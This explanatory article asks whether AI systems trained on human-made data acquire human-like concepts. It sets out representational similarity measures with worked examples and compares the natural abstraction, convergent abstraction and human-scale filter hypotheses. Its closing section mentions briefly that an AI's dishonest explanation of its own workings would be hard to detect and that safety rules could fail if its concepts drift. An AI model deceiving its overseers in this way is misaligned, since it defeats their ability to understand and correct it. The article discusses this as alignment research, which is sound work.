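# Do Human-Made Data and Human-Built Environments Give AI Systems Human-Like Concepts?

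## What the question means and how likeness between concepts is measured

Most artificial intelligence systems learn from things people have made. Vision systems learn from photographs people took, language models learn from text people wrote, and software agents and robots practise in programs and rooms people designed. Researchers in machine learning, neuroscience and philosophy ask whether this gives the systems human-like concepts, and how much it contributes compared with other causes.

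Suppose a developer trains a neural network, a program built from layers of simple adjustable units, on millions of photographs. After training, pictures of chairs produce similar patterns of activity inside the network, and pictures of dogs produce different ones. The network groups chairs together, much as a person would. Four things could have produced this grouping.

One reason an AI system might have human-like concepts is the structure of the world. Seats, backs and legs tend to occur together whether or not anyone has a word for "chair", so a system that models pictures well may learn to group them. The idea of natural abstractions extends this reasoning to concepts in general.

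Another is human selection of data. People usually photograph a chair upright and centred, and rarely from below. *A self-supervised domain-general learning framework for human ventral stream representation* raises the possibility that the close, centred views in ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, are critical for learning about objects. Developers then select from the images people have made. According to *Disentangling the Factors of Convergence between Brains and Computer Vision Models* (Raugel, Szafraniec and colleagues, 2025), the collection behind DINOv3, a family of vision models, began with public Instagram posts, street views and ImageNet. Content moderation left about 17 billion images, and curation kept 1.7 billion of those.

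Human labels and words can also make a network's concepts resemble human ones. If training rewards the network for answering "chair", the category comes with the task, and the network's output layer consists of human words from the start.

The remaining possible explanation is the design of the learner. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) points out that developers often aim to mimic human reasoning, which could push systems toward human-like representations even if other kinds of intelligence are possible. It adds that designs suited to the available computer chips tend to succeed, so separate systems may end up alike for reasons unrelated to the objects they represent, such as chairs.

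### Representations, concepts and kinds of training

A representation is the pattern of numbers inside a network that stands for an input. Huh and colleagues define it as a function $f: \mathcal{X} \to \mathbb{R}^n$, which assigns a list of $n$ numbers (a vector) to each input. Each vector is a point in $n$-dimensional space, where similar inputs usually lie close together. In *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023) stack these vectors into a matrix with one row per input and one column per neuron. Each layer has its own matrix, so a comparison has to specify the layer.

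A concept is a way of grouping things that a system uses to predict, judge or act, whether or not it has a word for the group. A tight cluster of chair pictures is evidence of a concept, but it is a concept only if something the system does depends on it. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) raises a related objection from the philosophy of mind, called the disjunction problem. Suppose a pattern of activity occurs with chairs and also with some stools. The pattern might stand for "chair" and sometimes occur by mistake, or it might stand for "chair or stool" and involve no mistake. Measures of how patterns vary together cannot distinguish these two readings, and the paper suggests that a more active, task-based analysis may be needed.

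Kinds of training differ in how much human description they contain. Pretraining is the first and broadest stage, and for language models it uses mostly human-written text. In self-supervised learning, the training task comes from the data itself, such as predicting the next word of a text or a hidden part of a picture. This requires no human labels, although people still chose the pictures. In reinforcement learning, the system makes its own attempts and receives a numerical reward, with no examples to copy. Such a system may never receive a human photograph or sentence, but people usually still wrote the game and its scoring rule.

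### The environment effect

All four sources predict that the network will group chairs together, so finding that it does favours none of them. More agreement of the same kind does not help much to decide between them. Quanta Magazine's *Distinct AI Models Seem To Converge On How They Encode Reality* (2026) explains that stronger models with the same training data may resemble one another only because they are better at picking up the quirks of that dataset. Agreement between models with different training data is stronger evidence, although even photograph collections from different websites reflect habits that photographers share.

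Separating the sources takes a comparison between training settings. Write $L(a, d)$ for the human-likeness, on some stated measure, of a learner $a$ after training in an environment $d$. The environment effect is

$$E = L(a, d_{\text{human-built}}) - L(a, d_{\text{other}}).$$

The learner $a$ has to be the same in both terms, with the same architecture (how the network's units connect), training task, number of examples and length of training. Published models rarely meet this condition. Raugel and colleagues note that earlier comparisons with the brain mostly used ready-made networks, which differ in architecture, objective and data at once. A more precise score doesn't solve the problem either. Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues (2025) point out in *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans* that a single number measures the degree of likeness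 but doesn't identify the factors that determine it.

Raugel and colleagues designed a nearly ideal test of how the type of training image affects a vision network. They trained three copies of one network, each with 300 million adjustable parameters, from scratch and with the same settings. One copy received 10 million ordinary photographs, another 10 million satellite images, and the third 10 million microscope images of cells. The training was self-supervised, without labels. Any systematic difference between the copies therefore comes from the type of image.

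In this design, the satellite and cell images reduce human selection but don't eliminate it, because satellite images show roads and roofs, and biologists choose which cells to stain. Raugel and colleagues also compared the networks with people who were looking at everyday scenes and objects, and only one of the three copies had trained on pictures of that kind. A higher score for that copy could partly reflect practice with such pictures.

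Holding the learner fixed also requires attention to small details. *A self-supervised domain-general learning framework for human ventral stream representation* describes six new models, each trained on a different set of images. The researchers had changed the random alterations applied to pictures during training to accommodate all the sets, so they also retrained the ImageNet baseline. *Characterizing Universal Object Representations Across Vision Models* compares models that differ in one design choice while the others stay approximately constant. This is a weakness because the comparison also reflects any remaining differences.

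### Tables of pairwise similarity

The quantity $L$ needs a measure, and there are many. They all face the same obstacle: neuron 12 in one network has no counterpart in another, and the two networks may not even have the same number of neurons. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, get around it by first measuring the similarity between every pair of examples within each network, and only then comparing the two tables. With the inner product as the measure of similarity, the entry for items $i$ and $j$ is

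$$K_{ij} = \langle f(x_i), f(x_j) \rangle.$$

In this invented example, systems A and B each place five objects on a line. Real representations have hundreds or thousands of dimensions, but one is enough to show the arithmetic.

| Object | Position in A | Position in B |
|---|---|---|
| chair | 0 | 3 |
| stool | 1 | 0 |
| table | 3 | 2 |
| cat | 8 | 7 |
| dog | 9 | 9 |

Both systems separate the furniture from the animals, but A puts the chair next to the stool, while B puts it next to the table.

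Neuroscientists compare such arrangements with representational similarity analysis (RSA). In *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis*, Nili, Wingfield and colleagues (2014) explain that RSA describes a brain region or a model by the distances between its responses to a set of stimuli, so that brains, behaviour and models can be compared in the same format. To compare two systems, researchers list the distances between all pairs of items in the same order for each system, then correlate the two lists. $N$ items form $N(N-1)/2$ distinct pairs, so the five objects give ten. For example, the distance from chair to stool is 1 in A and 3 in B, and the distance from chair to table is 3 in A and 1 in B. The rank correlation between the two full lists is 0.70.

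Centred kernel alignment (CKA) works on the full tables. Let $K$ and $L$ be the similarity tables of the two systems for the same $n$ items, and let $H = I_n - \frac{1}{n}\mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^\top$ be the matrix that subtracts averages, so that an offset common to all items drops out. The centred tables are $\tilde{K} = HKH$ and $\tilde{L} = HLH$, and the score is

$$\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{\sum_{i,j} \tilde{K}_{ij}\,\tilde{L}_{ij}}{\sqrt{\sum_{i,j} \tilde{K}_{ij}^2}\;\sqrt{\sum_{i,j} \tilde{L}_{ij}^2}}.$$

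The numerator multiplies the centred tables entry by entry and adds up the products. Apart from a constant factor, this sum is the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC), a measure of statistical dependence. Dividing by the denominator removes differences of scale. *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025) describes CKA as the cosine of the angle between the two centred tables. CKA runs from 0 to 1. For systems A and B, it reduces to the squared correlation between the two columns of positions, which is 0.82.

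Rotating a representation or scaling it uniformly doesn't change its CKA score. Kornblith and colleagues want this property because the axes of a network's space are largely arbitrary, while the distances between examples carry information. They reject measures that also stay unchanged under any invertible linear transformation, and prove that such a measure gives the same score to all full-rank representations with at least as many neurons as examples.

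Features with large variation dominate the tables in both CKA and RSA. *Representation Biases* (2026) describes how networks represent some features more strongly than others, partly because of how complex the features are or how common they are in the data. A strongly represented feature is not always important, so this weakness can make the measured likeness to people too high or too low.

### Fitting a rotation

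A more direct method turns one space until it lies as nearly as possible on top of the other. With the two representations as matrices $R$ and $R'$ of equal size, the orthogonal Procrustes distance is

$$m(R, R') = \min_{Q^\top Q = I} \lVert RQ - R' \rVert_F,$$

where $Q$ ranges over rotations and reflections, and the double bars stand for the square root of the sum of squared entries. Zero means a perfect fit. On a line the only available move is a flip, which does not help A and B, and their distance is $\sqrt{12}$, or about 3.5. Most of that comes from the chair.

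Unlike CKA, the distance depends on the scale of the two representations, so researchers often rescale them first. Klabunde and colleagues also describe a looser variant, linear regression, which allows stretching as well as turning. The more freedom the map has, the weaker a good fit is as evidence that the two spaces already had the same shape.

### Shared neighbours, and what close variants do to them

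The mutual nearest-neighbour score drops distances altogether and keeps only the identity of each item's closest companions. Write $\mathcal{N}_k^A(i)$ for the set of the $k$ items closest to item $i$ in system A. The score is

$$m_k = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{|\mathcal{N}_k^A(i) \cap \mathcal{N}_k^B(i)|}{k}.$$

Huh and colleagues prefer the neighbour score to CKA because the exact similarity between unrelated things, such as an orange and Bill Gates, may not matter. They also show that restricting the sum inside CKA to pairs that are neighbours in both systems, and counting every such pair equally, gives the neighbour score. The score also works across kinds of data, as long as the items come in matched pairs. For example, a vision model receives a picture and a language model receives its caption, and both count as item $i$.

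For the five objects, the neighbours are these, with the closest first.

| Object | Two nearest in A | Two nearest in B | Shared at k=1 | Shared at k=2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| chair | stool, table | table, stool | 0 | 2 |
| stool | chair, table | table, chair | 0 | 2 |
| table | stool, chair | chair, stool | 0 | 2 |
| cat | dog, table | dog, chair | 1 | 1 |
| dog | cat, table | cat, chair | 1 | 1 |

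The systems share 2 of 5 possible neighbours at $k=1$, for a score of 0.4, and 8 of 10 at $k=2$, for a score of 0.8. The score does not depend on the order of neighbours within a set, so the disagreement about chairs, stools and tables disappears at $k=2$.

Now suppose each object appears in three colours and from three camera angles, which makes nine versions of each and 45 items in all. In both systems, every version of an object is closer to the other versions of that object than to anything else. A learned from photographs, and places versions from the same angle closest together. B learned from captions, which mention colour but seldom the angle, and places versions of the same colour closest together. For a black chair from the front, A's two nearest neighbours are the white and brown chairs from the front, while B's are the black chairs from the two other angles. These sets have no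 member in common, and the same holds for all 45 items, so the score is 0 at $k=1$ and $k=2$. At $k=8$ each set contains all the other versions of the same object, so the score is 1.

The test becomes finer as the collection grows, because a fixed $k$ covers a smaller region, but both systems still group objects as before. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with cars. In a large collection, a vision model retrieves a car in the same pose, while a language model retrieves a caption about the same model of car. In a small collection, the two may agree only because nothing closer is available. A neighbour score therefore means little without $k$, the number of items $n$ and some idea of how similar the items are. One remedy is to let $k$ grow with the collection, and the paper includes a version with $k = n/100$.

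### Comparing networks with people and with brains

The measures so far can compare any two systems. Human-likeness needs data from people, and one common source is the odd-one-out task. A participant looks at pictures of three objects and clicks on the one that does not belong. *From photos to sketches* describes a version in which participants received no instructions about strategy, so they could go by shape, use or anything else that seemed relevant. The similarity of objects $i$ and $j$ is then the probability that people leave them together:

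$$p(i,j) = \frac{\text{trials with } i, j \text{ and some third object, where people picked the third}}{\text{all trials with } i, j \text{ and some third object}}.$$

Mahner and colleagues take a network's vectors $z_i$, $z_j$ and $z_k$ for the three pictures, compute the dot product of each pair, and treat the pair with the largest value as belonging together. The remaining object is the network's odd one out. The odd-one-out accuracy is the share of triplets on which the network's choice matches the human one. Their human data consist of 4.7 million judgments on 1,854 objects, a small sample of the about one billion triplets those objects can form.

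Random choice gives an accuracy of one third. The upper limit is well below 100%, because people disagree with one another. Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels*, put it at 66.67% for the same kind of judgment, so a network at 60% would be close to the limit. When distance replaces the dot product, the invented systems A and B agree on all of their ten triplets except chair, stool and table.

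Brain recordings are the other main source. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks blood flow and shows where activity occurs; magnetoencephalography (MEG) picks up magnetic fields and shows when. People look at $n$ images in the scanner, and the network processes the same images. If $X$ holds the network's activity and $Y$ the brain's, researchers look for weights $W$ that turn one into the other:

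$$\min_{W}\; \lVert Y - XW \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert W \rVert_2^2.$$

The term with $\lambda$ penalises large weights, which keeps the model from fitting noise. Raugel and colleagues fit $W$ on four fifths of the images and predict brain activity for the remaining fifth, rotating which fifth is held out. The score is the correlation between predicted and measured activity. This method has its own bias, because the weights can amplify a feature that is faint in the network and suppress one that dominates it. A network may therefore predict the brain well even if it arranges the pictures quite differently from the brain. Odd-one-out accuracy uses raw dot products, without fitted weights, so the two measures can rank the same networks differently.

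### Chance levels and untrained networks

The expected score for two systems with nothing in common is not zero, so a score of 0.4 does not by itself show partial agreement. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) estimate the chance level by keeping one system's items in place and shuffling the other's, so that A's chair might be matched with B's dog. They recompute the score over many shuffles. For the neighbour score, the expected value after shuffling is exactly $k/(n-1)$. The following values are for the five invented objects.

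| Measure | A against B | Average after shuffling |
|---|---|---|
| Neighbour score, k=1 | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| Neighbour score, k=2 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| RSA (rank correlation) | 0.70 | 0 |
| CKA | 0.82 | 0.25 |
| Odd-one-out agreement | 0.90 | 0.33 |

Koepke and colleagues rescale a score $s$ with chance level $c$ as $(s-c)/(1-c)$, using $k/n$ as a close approximation to $c$ in large collections. With the exact chance level, the score of 0.4 at $k=1$ becomes 0.2, and the score of 0.8 at $k=2$ becomes 0.6. Scores from shuffled pairings also vary around the chance level. Of the 120 possible pairings of five objects, 44 give a neighbour score of 0.4 or more at $k=1$, and 16 give 0.8 or more at $k=2$. Neither result would therefore be strong evidence that A and B are related, and serious comparisons use hundreds of items or more.

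Gröger and colleagues identify two ways in which the size of a network raises raw scores without any real likeness. For measures such as CKA, the chance level grows with the number of dimensions relative to the number of items, so wide networks look more alike than narrow ones. Depth also raises scores because researchers often compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match. Deeper networks have more pairs of layers to compare, so the highest score tends to be higher by chance. The remedy is to repeat the whole search on shuffled data and compare the reported maximum with the maxima from those searches. Shuffling does not explain why agreement exceeds chance.

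An untrained network is a necessary control because it can score above the shuffled level without having learned anything. Its weights are random, but two nearly identical pictures still produce nearly identical activity, and many vision networks are built to favour local patterns. Its score therefore comes from the network's design and the choice of test pictures. Raugel and colleagues measure how well a network predicts brain activity both before and during training, and Huh and colleagues include one randomly initialised network among the 78 vision models they compare.

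The untrained score, $L_0$, cancels out of the environment effect, since

$$E = \big[L(a, d_{\text{human-built}}) - L_0\big] - \big[L(a, d_{\text{other}}) - L_0\big],$$

but the two brackets are worth knowing separately. Suppose an untrained network scores 0.10, the same network scores 0.25 after training on satellite images, and it scores 0.30 after training on ordinary photographs. The environment effect is 0.05. Training on either kind of image accounts for a gain of 0.15, three times as much. If the satellite network had scored 0.05 instead, the effect would be 0.25, and a fifth of it would come from satellite training making the network less human-like than it was before it had learned anything.

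## Three explanations of why AI concepts might resemble ours

Researchers disagree about how large the environment effect should be because they disagree about what makes concepts human-like. John Wentworth, who works on AI alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend), attributes human-like concepts mainly to the structure of the world. Jan Kulveit, who studies complex systems at Charles University in Prague, points to everything that learners share, including their senses and their design. Margot Stakenborg, whose background is in theoretical physics and philosophy, argued in 2026 that AI models agree largely because people measured, selected and described the data for all of them.

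### Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis

A pencil contains an enormous number of atoms, but someone across the room can predict most of its effects on its surroundings from its position, shape and colour. The Topos Institute's *Abstraction = Information at a Distance*, a set of slides by Wentworth, treats abstraction as this kind of summary, which keeps whatever information about one part of the world is relevant far away.

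The natural abstraction hypothesis builds on this. According to *Natural Abstraction*, an overview page on the forum LessWrong, it holds that such summaries are short for most systems, that a wide variety of learners will arrive at roughly the same ones, and that these are the concepts people ordinarily use. Each claim could be true without the others. For example, the world might allow short summaries that no human has thought of.

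In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) state part of the idea mathematically. A latent variable, such as the bias of a coin, is a quantity that a model does not observe directly but uses to explain observations. Let $X_1$ and $X_2$ be two observable parts of a system and $\Lambda$ a latent variable. $\Lambda$ is a natural latent if it satisfies two conditions, mediation and redundancy.

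Mediation means that for someone who knows $\Lambda$, neither part gives any further information about the other:

$$P[X_1, X_2 \mid \Lambda] = P[X_1 \mid \Lambda]\,P[X_2 \mid \Lambda], \quad \text{or equivalently} \quad I(X_1; X_2 \mid \Lambda) = 0.$$

Here $I$ is mutual information, the number of bits that one variable reveals about another. Redundancy means that either part alone is enough to work out $\Lambda$:

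$$H(\Lambda \mid X_1) = H(\Lambda \mid X_2) = 0.$$

$H$ is entropy, the uncertainty that remains, also measured in bits. A fair coin flip has one bit of entropy. Real systems usually satisfy the conditions only approximately, and a small error $\epsilon$ then replaces the zeros. In a gas at equilibrium, for example, temperature nearly satisfies them. A thermometer gives nearly the same reading in any region, and someone who already knows the temperature can learn almost nothing about the motion of molecules in one region from their motion in another.

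### A coin flipped 2,000 times

Suppose someone flips a coin of unknown bias 2,000 times. Let $X_1$ be the first 1,000 flips, $X_2$ the last 1,000, and $\Lambda$ the probability of heads, with all values from 0 to 1 equally likely at the start. Mediation holds exactly, because for someone who knows $\Lambda$, the results of one half don't help to predict the other. Redundancy holds approximately, because either half gives nearly the same estimate of $\Lambda$. For example, a coin with a 70% chance of heads will land heads about 700 times in each half, give or take about 15.

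Rounding the bias to the nearest tenth lets us measure the remaining uncertainty in bits. Before any flips, the rounded bias has about 3.4 bits of entropy. After 1,000 flips, about 0.3 bits remain, nearly all of it from coins whose bias is close to the border between two rounded values. However, the two halves of the flips are not quite independent given the rounded value, because coins that both round to 0.7 can still have slightly different biases. Finer rounding improves mediation but worsens redundancy.

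Other summaries of the flips fail one of the conditions badly. You can usually tell from either half whether the coin favours heads, but knowing this doesn't satisfy mediation, because the bias might still be 0.6 or 0.9, and the first half helps to tell which. The complete list of the first 1,000 flips satisfies mediation trivially, since it leaves nothing to learn about $X_1$, but nobody could reconstruct it from the second half.

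The central theorem is that any variable satisfying mediation determines any variable satisfying redundancy. To prove the exact case, suppose $\Lambda$ satisfies mediation and $\Lambda'$ satisfies redundancy, so that $\Lambda' = f_1(X_1) = f_2(X_2)$ for some functions $f_1$ and $f_2$. For any fixed value of $\Lambda$, $X_1$ and $X_2$ are independent, so $f_1(X_1)$ and $f_2(X_2)$ are too. But both equal $\Lambda'$, and a variable can be independent of itself only if it is constant. Each value of $\Lambda$ therefore determines a single value of $\Lambda'$.

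Wentworth and Lorell also calculate an approximate case, in which $\Lambda'$ is the majority result of the first 1,000 flips. Someone who has seen only the second half of the flips has, on average, 0.058 bits of uncertainty about that majority. Most of this comes from coins within about 0.03 of fair, which make up about 6% of the possibilities and for which the majority is close to a toss-up. By the theorem, someone who knows the bias has at most $0 + 2 \times 0.058$, or about 0.12, bits of uncertainty about the majority.

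### What the translation theorem proves and leaves open

The translation result concerns two agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about $X_1$ and $X_2$ but may explain them with different latent variables, $\Lambda^A$ and $\Lambda^B$. Both variables satisfy mediation. Wentworth and Lorell prove that Alice can guarantee that $\Lambda^A$ is a function of $\Lambda^B$, whatever variable Bob uses, if and only if $\Lambda^A$ is a natural latent.

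The "if" part follows from the central theorem. For the "only if" part, Bob can use $X_1$ itself or $X_2$ itself as his latent variable. Alice's variable can be a function of Bob's in both cases only if $X_1$ and $X_2$ each determine it alone, which is the redundancy condition. Bob's variable need not be a function of Alice's, since he may keep details that she has discarded. If both use natural latents, each variable determines the other.

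A human and a neural network might not meet the theorem's assumptions. They may predict different things or divide the world into different parts, and the network's internal variables may not account for all the dependence between those parts. Natural latents also do not always exist. An exact one requires a quantity that each part fully determines, and the parts must share no other information. The theorem does not show that "chair" or "promise" comes close to meeting these requirements.

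Even where the theorem applies, it covers only what information a system has, not how the system arranges it. If Bob memorises the first 1,000 flips, he has enough information to estimate the coin's bias well, but he may never calculate that estimate or use it. The distances between his memories of different coins also need not resemble the distances between Alice's estimates. A system could therefore satisfy the translation guarantee and still score poorly on RSA or CKA.

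Wentworth and Lorell offer an intuitive argument that learners use natural latents. A natural latent contains the least information that satisfies mediation, so it should suit a system with limited capacity between its input and its predictions. It also contains the most information that any single part can supply, so it should suit a system that must work even when individual inputs fail. The argument is plausible for large neural networks, which face both problems, but it's not a proof.

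Another difficulty is that the structure of the world favours accurate concepts, and human ones may not be the most accurate. *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?* therefore divides concepts into kinds. People have replaced their theories of basic physics many times since ancient Greece, but have kept roughly the same concept of a dog. A more capable AI system may therefore replace human concepts in physics and mathematics but keep "dog", because there is no better way to tell dogs from other things. Specialised concepts depend on a purpose, and nobody would form the concept "pawn" without chess. If this is right, Wentworth's idea gives much stronger reason to expect human-like concepts of everyday objects than human-like concepts in general.

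### The dispute over sensors and goals

*Abstractions are not Natural*, a post on LessWrong, objects more broadly that when two systems arrive at the same concepts, it is almost entirely because the systems are alike. A system with a black-and-white camera won't form a concept of blue. A system with unlimited memory has less need for concepts, because it can store a separate response to every situation.

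The post's main example is a game on a six-by-six board of pixels, each black or white. Two systems see the same board, have the same abilities and must keep their programs short. They differ only in their goals. System A earns points for black pixels in the top half and white pixels in the bottom half. System B earns points for white pixels around the rim and black pixels in the inner square. A would benefit from the categories "top half" and "bottom half", and B from "rim" and "middle".

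In a reply under the post, a defender of the hypothesis argues that systems need mostly the same environment but not the same senses. Humans can't see infrared or radio waves, but they formed concepts of both once they became capable enough. The defender says systems don't need the same goals either, and that a failure to converge under different goals would count strongly against the hypothesis. But the goals do have to reward general-purpose abilities, and the systems have to acquire them. A narrow system may use only some of the available concepts. The defender also claims that the natural concepts in an environment form a discrete set, so two systems may use different members of the set but shouldn't end up with a continuous range of slightly different concepts.

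Another commenter modified the game by putting both systems on the same board, so that A needs B's categories as well as its own to predict what B will do. This helps explain why an AI system that works among people might learn human concepts it has no other use for, although the cause is then the presence of people rather than the structure of nature in general.

The pixel game is weaker evidence against Wentworth than it seems. Each game starts from a random board, so the pixels in the top half share nothing that could be inferred from any one of them. The environment therefore has no natural latent, and the only useful categories come from the scoring rule. The example shows that goals can create concepts where the environment has none, but it doesn't test whether goals override concepts that the environment does provide, such as solid objects.

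If the defender can attribute every failure to converge to a lack of general ability, no result can contradict the hypothesis. It becomes testable only if someone specifies in advance how capable a system must be and which concepts it should then have. The original post similarly objects that adding enough conditions about senses, constraints and goals leaves only the trivial claim that identical systems form identical concepts.

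### Kulveit's convergent abstraction hypothesis

Kulveit (2026), in *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis*, proposes that concepts converge in the same way as the bodies of sharks and dolphins. Their ancestors were very different, but they evolved similar bodies because both need to move quickly through water. The similarity also depends on an animal's other features, since squid hunt in the same water but have no backbone and evolved a different shape.

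Some pressures on learners are nearly universal. Computation uses energy, so every learner benefits from compressing its data. An exact physical description of an apple would have about $10^{25}$ degrees of freedom, but describing it as an object with a position and a momentum takes only a few numbers. Kulveit therefore expects concepts of solid bodies to appear in animal brains, in vision models and even in video compression software.

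Other causes of agreement apply to fewer learners. All learners encounter the same physics, but only some operate near the human scale of one metre, one second and one kilogram. Animals that rely on sight form different concepts from animals that rely on smell or sonar. AI systems trained on human data also have that data in common with people. Kulveit illustrates this with imaginary aliens, who should discover arithmetic and geometry whatever their size. If they live at a scale similar to ours, they should also have something like our concepts of containers, tools and obstacles. They should develop concepts of chairs, money, smiles and promises only if they study the Earth or train on human data.

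The design of the learner matters too. Kulveit cites work by Fort and colleagues, who required image classifiers to give consistent answers for the same picture at several resolutions. The classifiers' categories became more like human ones, and tiny malicious changes to a picture fooled them less often. On this reading, images from the internet lead to human-like visual concepts only when the learner has a suitable architecture.

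Kulveit accepts natural latents as one important cause of convergence, so the disagreement is about what can be inferred from it. If similar learners under similar pressures agree, their agreement might reflect the world or only what the learners have in common. Kulveit considers the convergent hypothesis the weaker claim, and therefore the more likely one.

Some commenters doubted that the two positions really differ. Wings evolved several times because the laws of flight leave few alternatives, so convergent evolution and physical law seem to describe the same fact. One commenter added that the pressures that matter, predicting well and using few resources, apply to almost every learner. But the positions do differ on what would happen if researchers kept the data fixed and changed the architecture. Wentworth's hypothesis predicts that capable learners would still agree, while Kulveit's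 allows them to diverge.

One commenter argued that natural groups require a natural way of measuring similarity, and that nobody has shown that one exists. For example, very dark red and very dark blue are close together when described by their amounts of red, green and blue, but far apart when described by hue. Another commenter replied that information theory avoids the problem. Points from two sources can lie on a plane in a pattern so distorted that no clusters are visible, and an observer can still infer fairly well which source produced each point.

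The reply works for the definition of a natural latent, because relabelling a variable's values one-to-one changes neither entropy nor mutual information. It works less well for actual learners, because a neural network finds some patterns much more easily than others, depending on its design and the format of its input. The choice of coordinates therefore still matters as a property of the learner, as one would expect from Kulveit's hypothesis.

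The terms "similar pressures" and "similar environments" in Kulveit's hypothesis have no precise meaning, so almost any agreement or disagreement between human and AI concepts could fit it after the fact. Kulveit's list of causes is still useful to experimenters, who can change one cause at a time.

### Stakenborg's human-scale world

Stakenborg accepts that AI models are becoming more alike but disputes the usual explanation. She argues against both Wentworth's hypothesis and the Platonic representation hypothesis, the idea that capable models converge on one shared model of reality. She thinks models converge instead on the statistics of the human-scale world, as it appears through human instruments and choices.

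People filter the data in two stages. They first build cameras that record the light human eyes can see, at frame rates that suit human vision, and microphones for the range of human hearing. They then choose what to photograph, write down and keep. On this account, popular training collections such as Common Crawl (pages copied from the web), Wikipedia and ImageNet are different samples of one source, the human internet. A vision model and a language model both learn about cars from records people made while dealing with cars, so their agreement requires no deeper explanation. Stakenborg also names shared learning biases, such as a preference for simple solutions, as a cause.

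This is a strong argument about evidence, because it extends the problem of shared training data from single datasets to the whole human internet. *The Concept of Representation in ML* reaches a compatible conclusion from the philosophy of mind. Agreement between models is evidence that they share a statistical model of whatever produced their data, but it doesn't show that they have recovered the structure of reality. But neither argument shows that Wentworth is wrong, because his hypothesis predicts the same agreement.

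Stakenborg argues that the filter would remain even if developers pooled every kind of data, such as photographs, satellite images, medical scans and protein structures. In her view, the collection would still contain only what people had measured. Researchers chose the satellites' resolution and coverage, and medical scans follow the diagnostic categories of human medicine.

Pooling datasets removes distortions that differ between them but keeps those they all share. Suppose ten laboratories flip a fair coin equally often, and each records every head but only half of the tails. Heads will make up about two thirds of the pooled record, however many flips it contains. If five of the laboratories instead record every tail but only half of the heads, the pooled share of heads will be about one half, which is correct. The reply to Stakenborg therefore works for distortions caused by photographers'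 habits, which have little influence on protein data, but not for distortions common to all human measurement.

It's less clear that all of this data has much of importance in common. Data isn't human-like merely because a person built the instrument that collected it. X-ray crystallography, for example, reveals structures that no human sense can detect. Stakenborg points out that physicists built the Large Hadron Collider partly because theory had already predicted the Higgs boson. The theory determined where they looked, but not whether the particle would be there. Human choices like this limit which parts of the world a model learns about, which is different from imposing human categories on those parts.

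Stakenborg uses physics to question whether a single best description of the world exists. The entropy of a gas measures how many microscopic states fit a large-scale description. Because positions and speeds vary continuously, physicists must divide the possibilities into cells to count them, and the answer depends on the size of the cells. Temperature also has no single microscopic basis. In a simple gas it corresponds to the average energy of the molecules' motion, but this definition fails for radiation. She concludes that even Wentworth's favourite example involves choices that the physics doesn't determine.

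The argument only partly weakens the case for natural latents. A natural latent needs no single microscopic basis, because its definition refers to how the parts of a system are related. Different regions of the gas yield the same temperature whatever cells a physicist uses to count states. A defender can add that temperature would help even a learner who cares about only one molecule, since collisions soon erase most other information about where that molecule will go. But the definition requires dividing the gas into regions that each contain many molecules, and Wentworth and Lorell assume that the agents agree on such a division. Stakenborg's objection applies to that assumption. The best available answer is that physics gives a reason to choose parts that are compact in space and time.

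Stakenborg also argues that theories for different scales don't merge smoothly. For example, bright patterns called caustics fall between the physics of light waves and the physics of light rays, and neither theory describes them well alone. More data from more scales might therefore produce a patchwork of descriptions rather than a unified one. That would count against a single shared model of reality, but capable learners could still converge if they all ended up with the same patchwork. Physicists already use different concepts for atoms and planets. Stakenborg allows that strong convergence may hold across a wide range of human-relevant scales, which include those of chairs and dogs.

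In her most distinctive prediction, she suggests that a model trained only on data from other scales, such as quantum simulations, cosmological data or protein folding, might form concepts with no obvious human counterpart. This is a conjecture, and it needs careful interpretation, because a model that has never received any information about chairs will lack the concept of a chair on every account, including Wentworth's.

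### What each position predicts

Each explanation implies how human-likeness should change when researchers alter one part of the training. None of them is quantitative, so the predictions below cover only the direction and rough size of the change.

| What researchers change | Wentworth: natural abstraction | Kulveit: convergent abstraction | Stakenborg: human-scale filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data: everyday scenes that nobody selected or framed | Little change for everyday objects | Little change for objects, because scale and sensors stay the same | A noticeable loss, though human scale and human cameras remain |
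| Data: another physical scale, such as proteins or galaxies | Different concepts, which other capable learners would share | Arithmetic and geometry remain, everyday categories mostly don't | Different concepts, perhaps with no human counterpart |
| Labels: none, with the same photographs | Little change | Little change for objects, more for social concepts such as money | Little change, because people still chose the photographs |
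| Learner: a different architecture or goal, with the same data | Little change if the learner is capable and general | Possibly a large change | Some change, because shared learning biases contribute |

All three explanations predict that a network will group everyday objects without labels, so removing labels barely helps distinguish between them. Changing the learner is the clearest way to test Wentworth's explanation against Kulveit's. Testing Wentworth's against Stakenborg's would require recordings of ordinary places that no person had framed or selected. In that comparison, Wentworth's hypothesis implies an environment effect near zero for everyday objects, while Stakenborg's argument implies a positive one. Data from another scale is a poorer test because it changes which objects are present as well as who chose them.

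### Reading an AI's thoughts and setting its goals

Interpretability researchers try to understand what a neural network is doing by studying its internal activity. This is much easier if capable systems share most human concepts, because the task then resembles translating between two languages with similar vocabularies. *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?* compares the harder case to a modern physicist trying to explain electronics to people in the year 500. Even an honest explanation might not be understandable, and a dishonest one would be hard to detect. Stakenborg's argument also implies that features researchers have catalogued in today's models might not recur in systems that learn from very different data.

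The same question affects how people could give an AI system a goal, because a system can pursue only goals that it can represent. A system meant to make paperclips, for example, needs an internal category that matches paperclips. *Convergence of abstractions* describes a possible strategy, which is to train a system until its model of the world accurately represents human values, then build a simpler decision-making process that uses this representation as its target. This would be easier if the environment largely determined which concepts a system learns.

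A goal of this kind can also fail later. *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?* considers a system whose safety rules refer to human beings. If the system revises its picture of the world so much that none of its categories matches "human being" any longer, the rules may stop working as intended.

### Having a concept and being motivated by it

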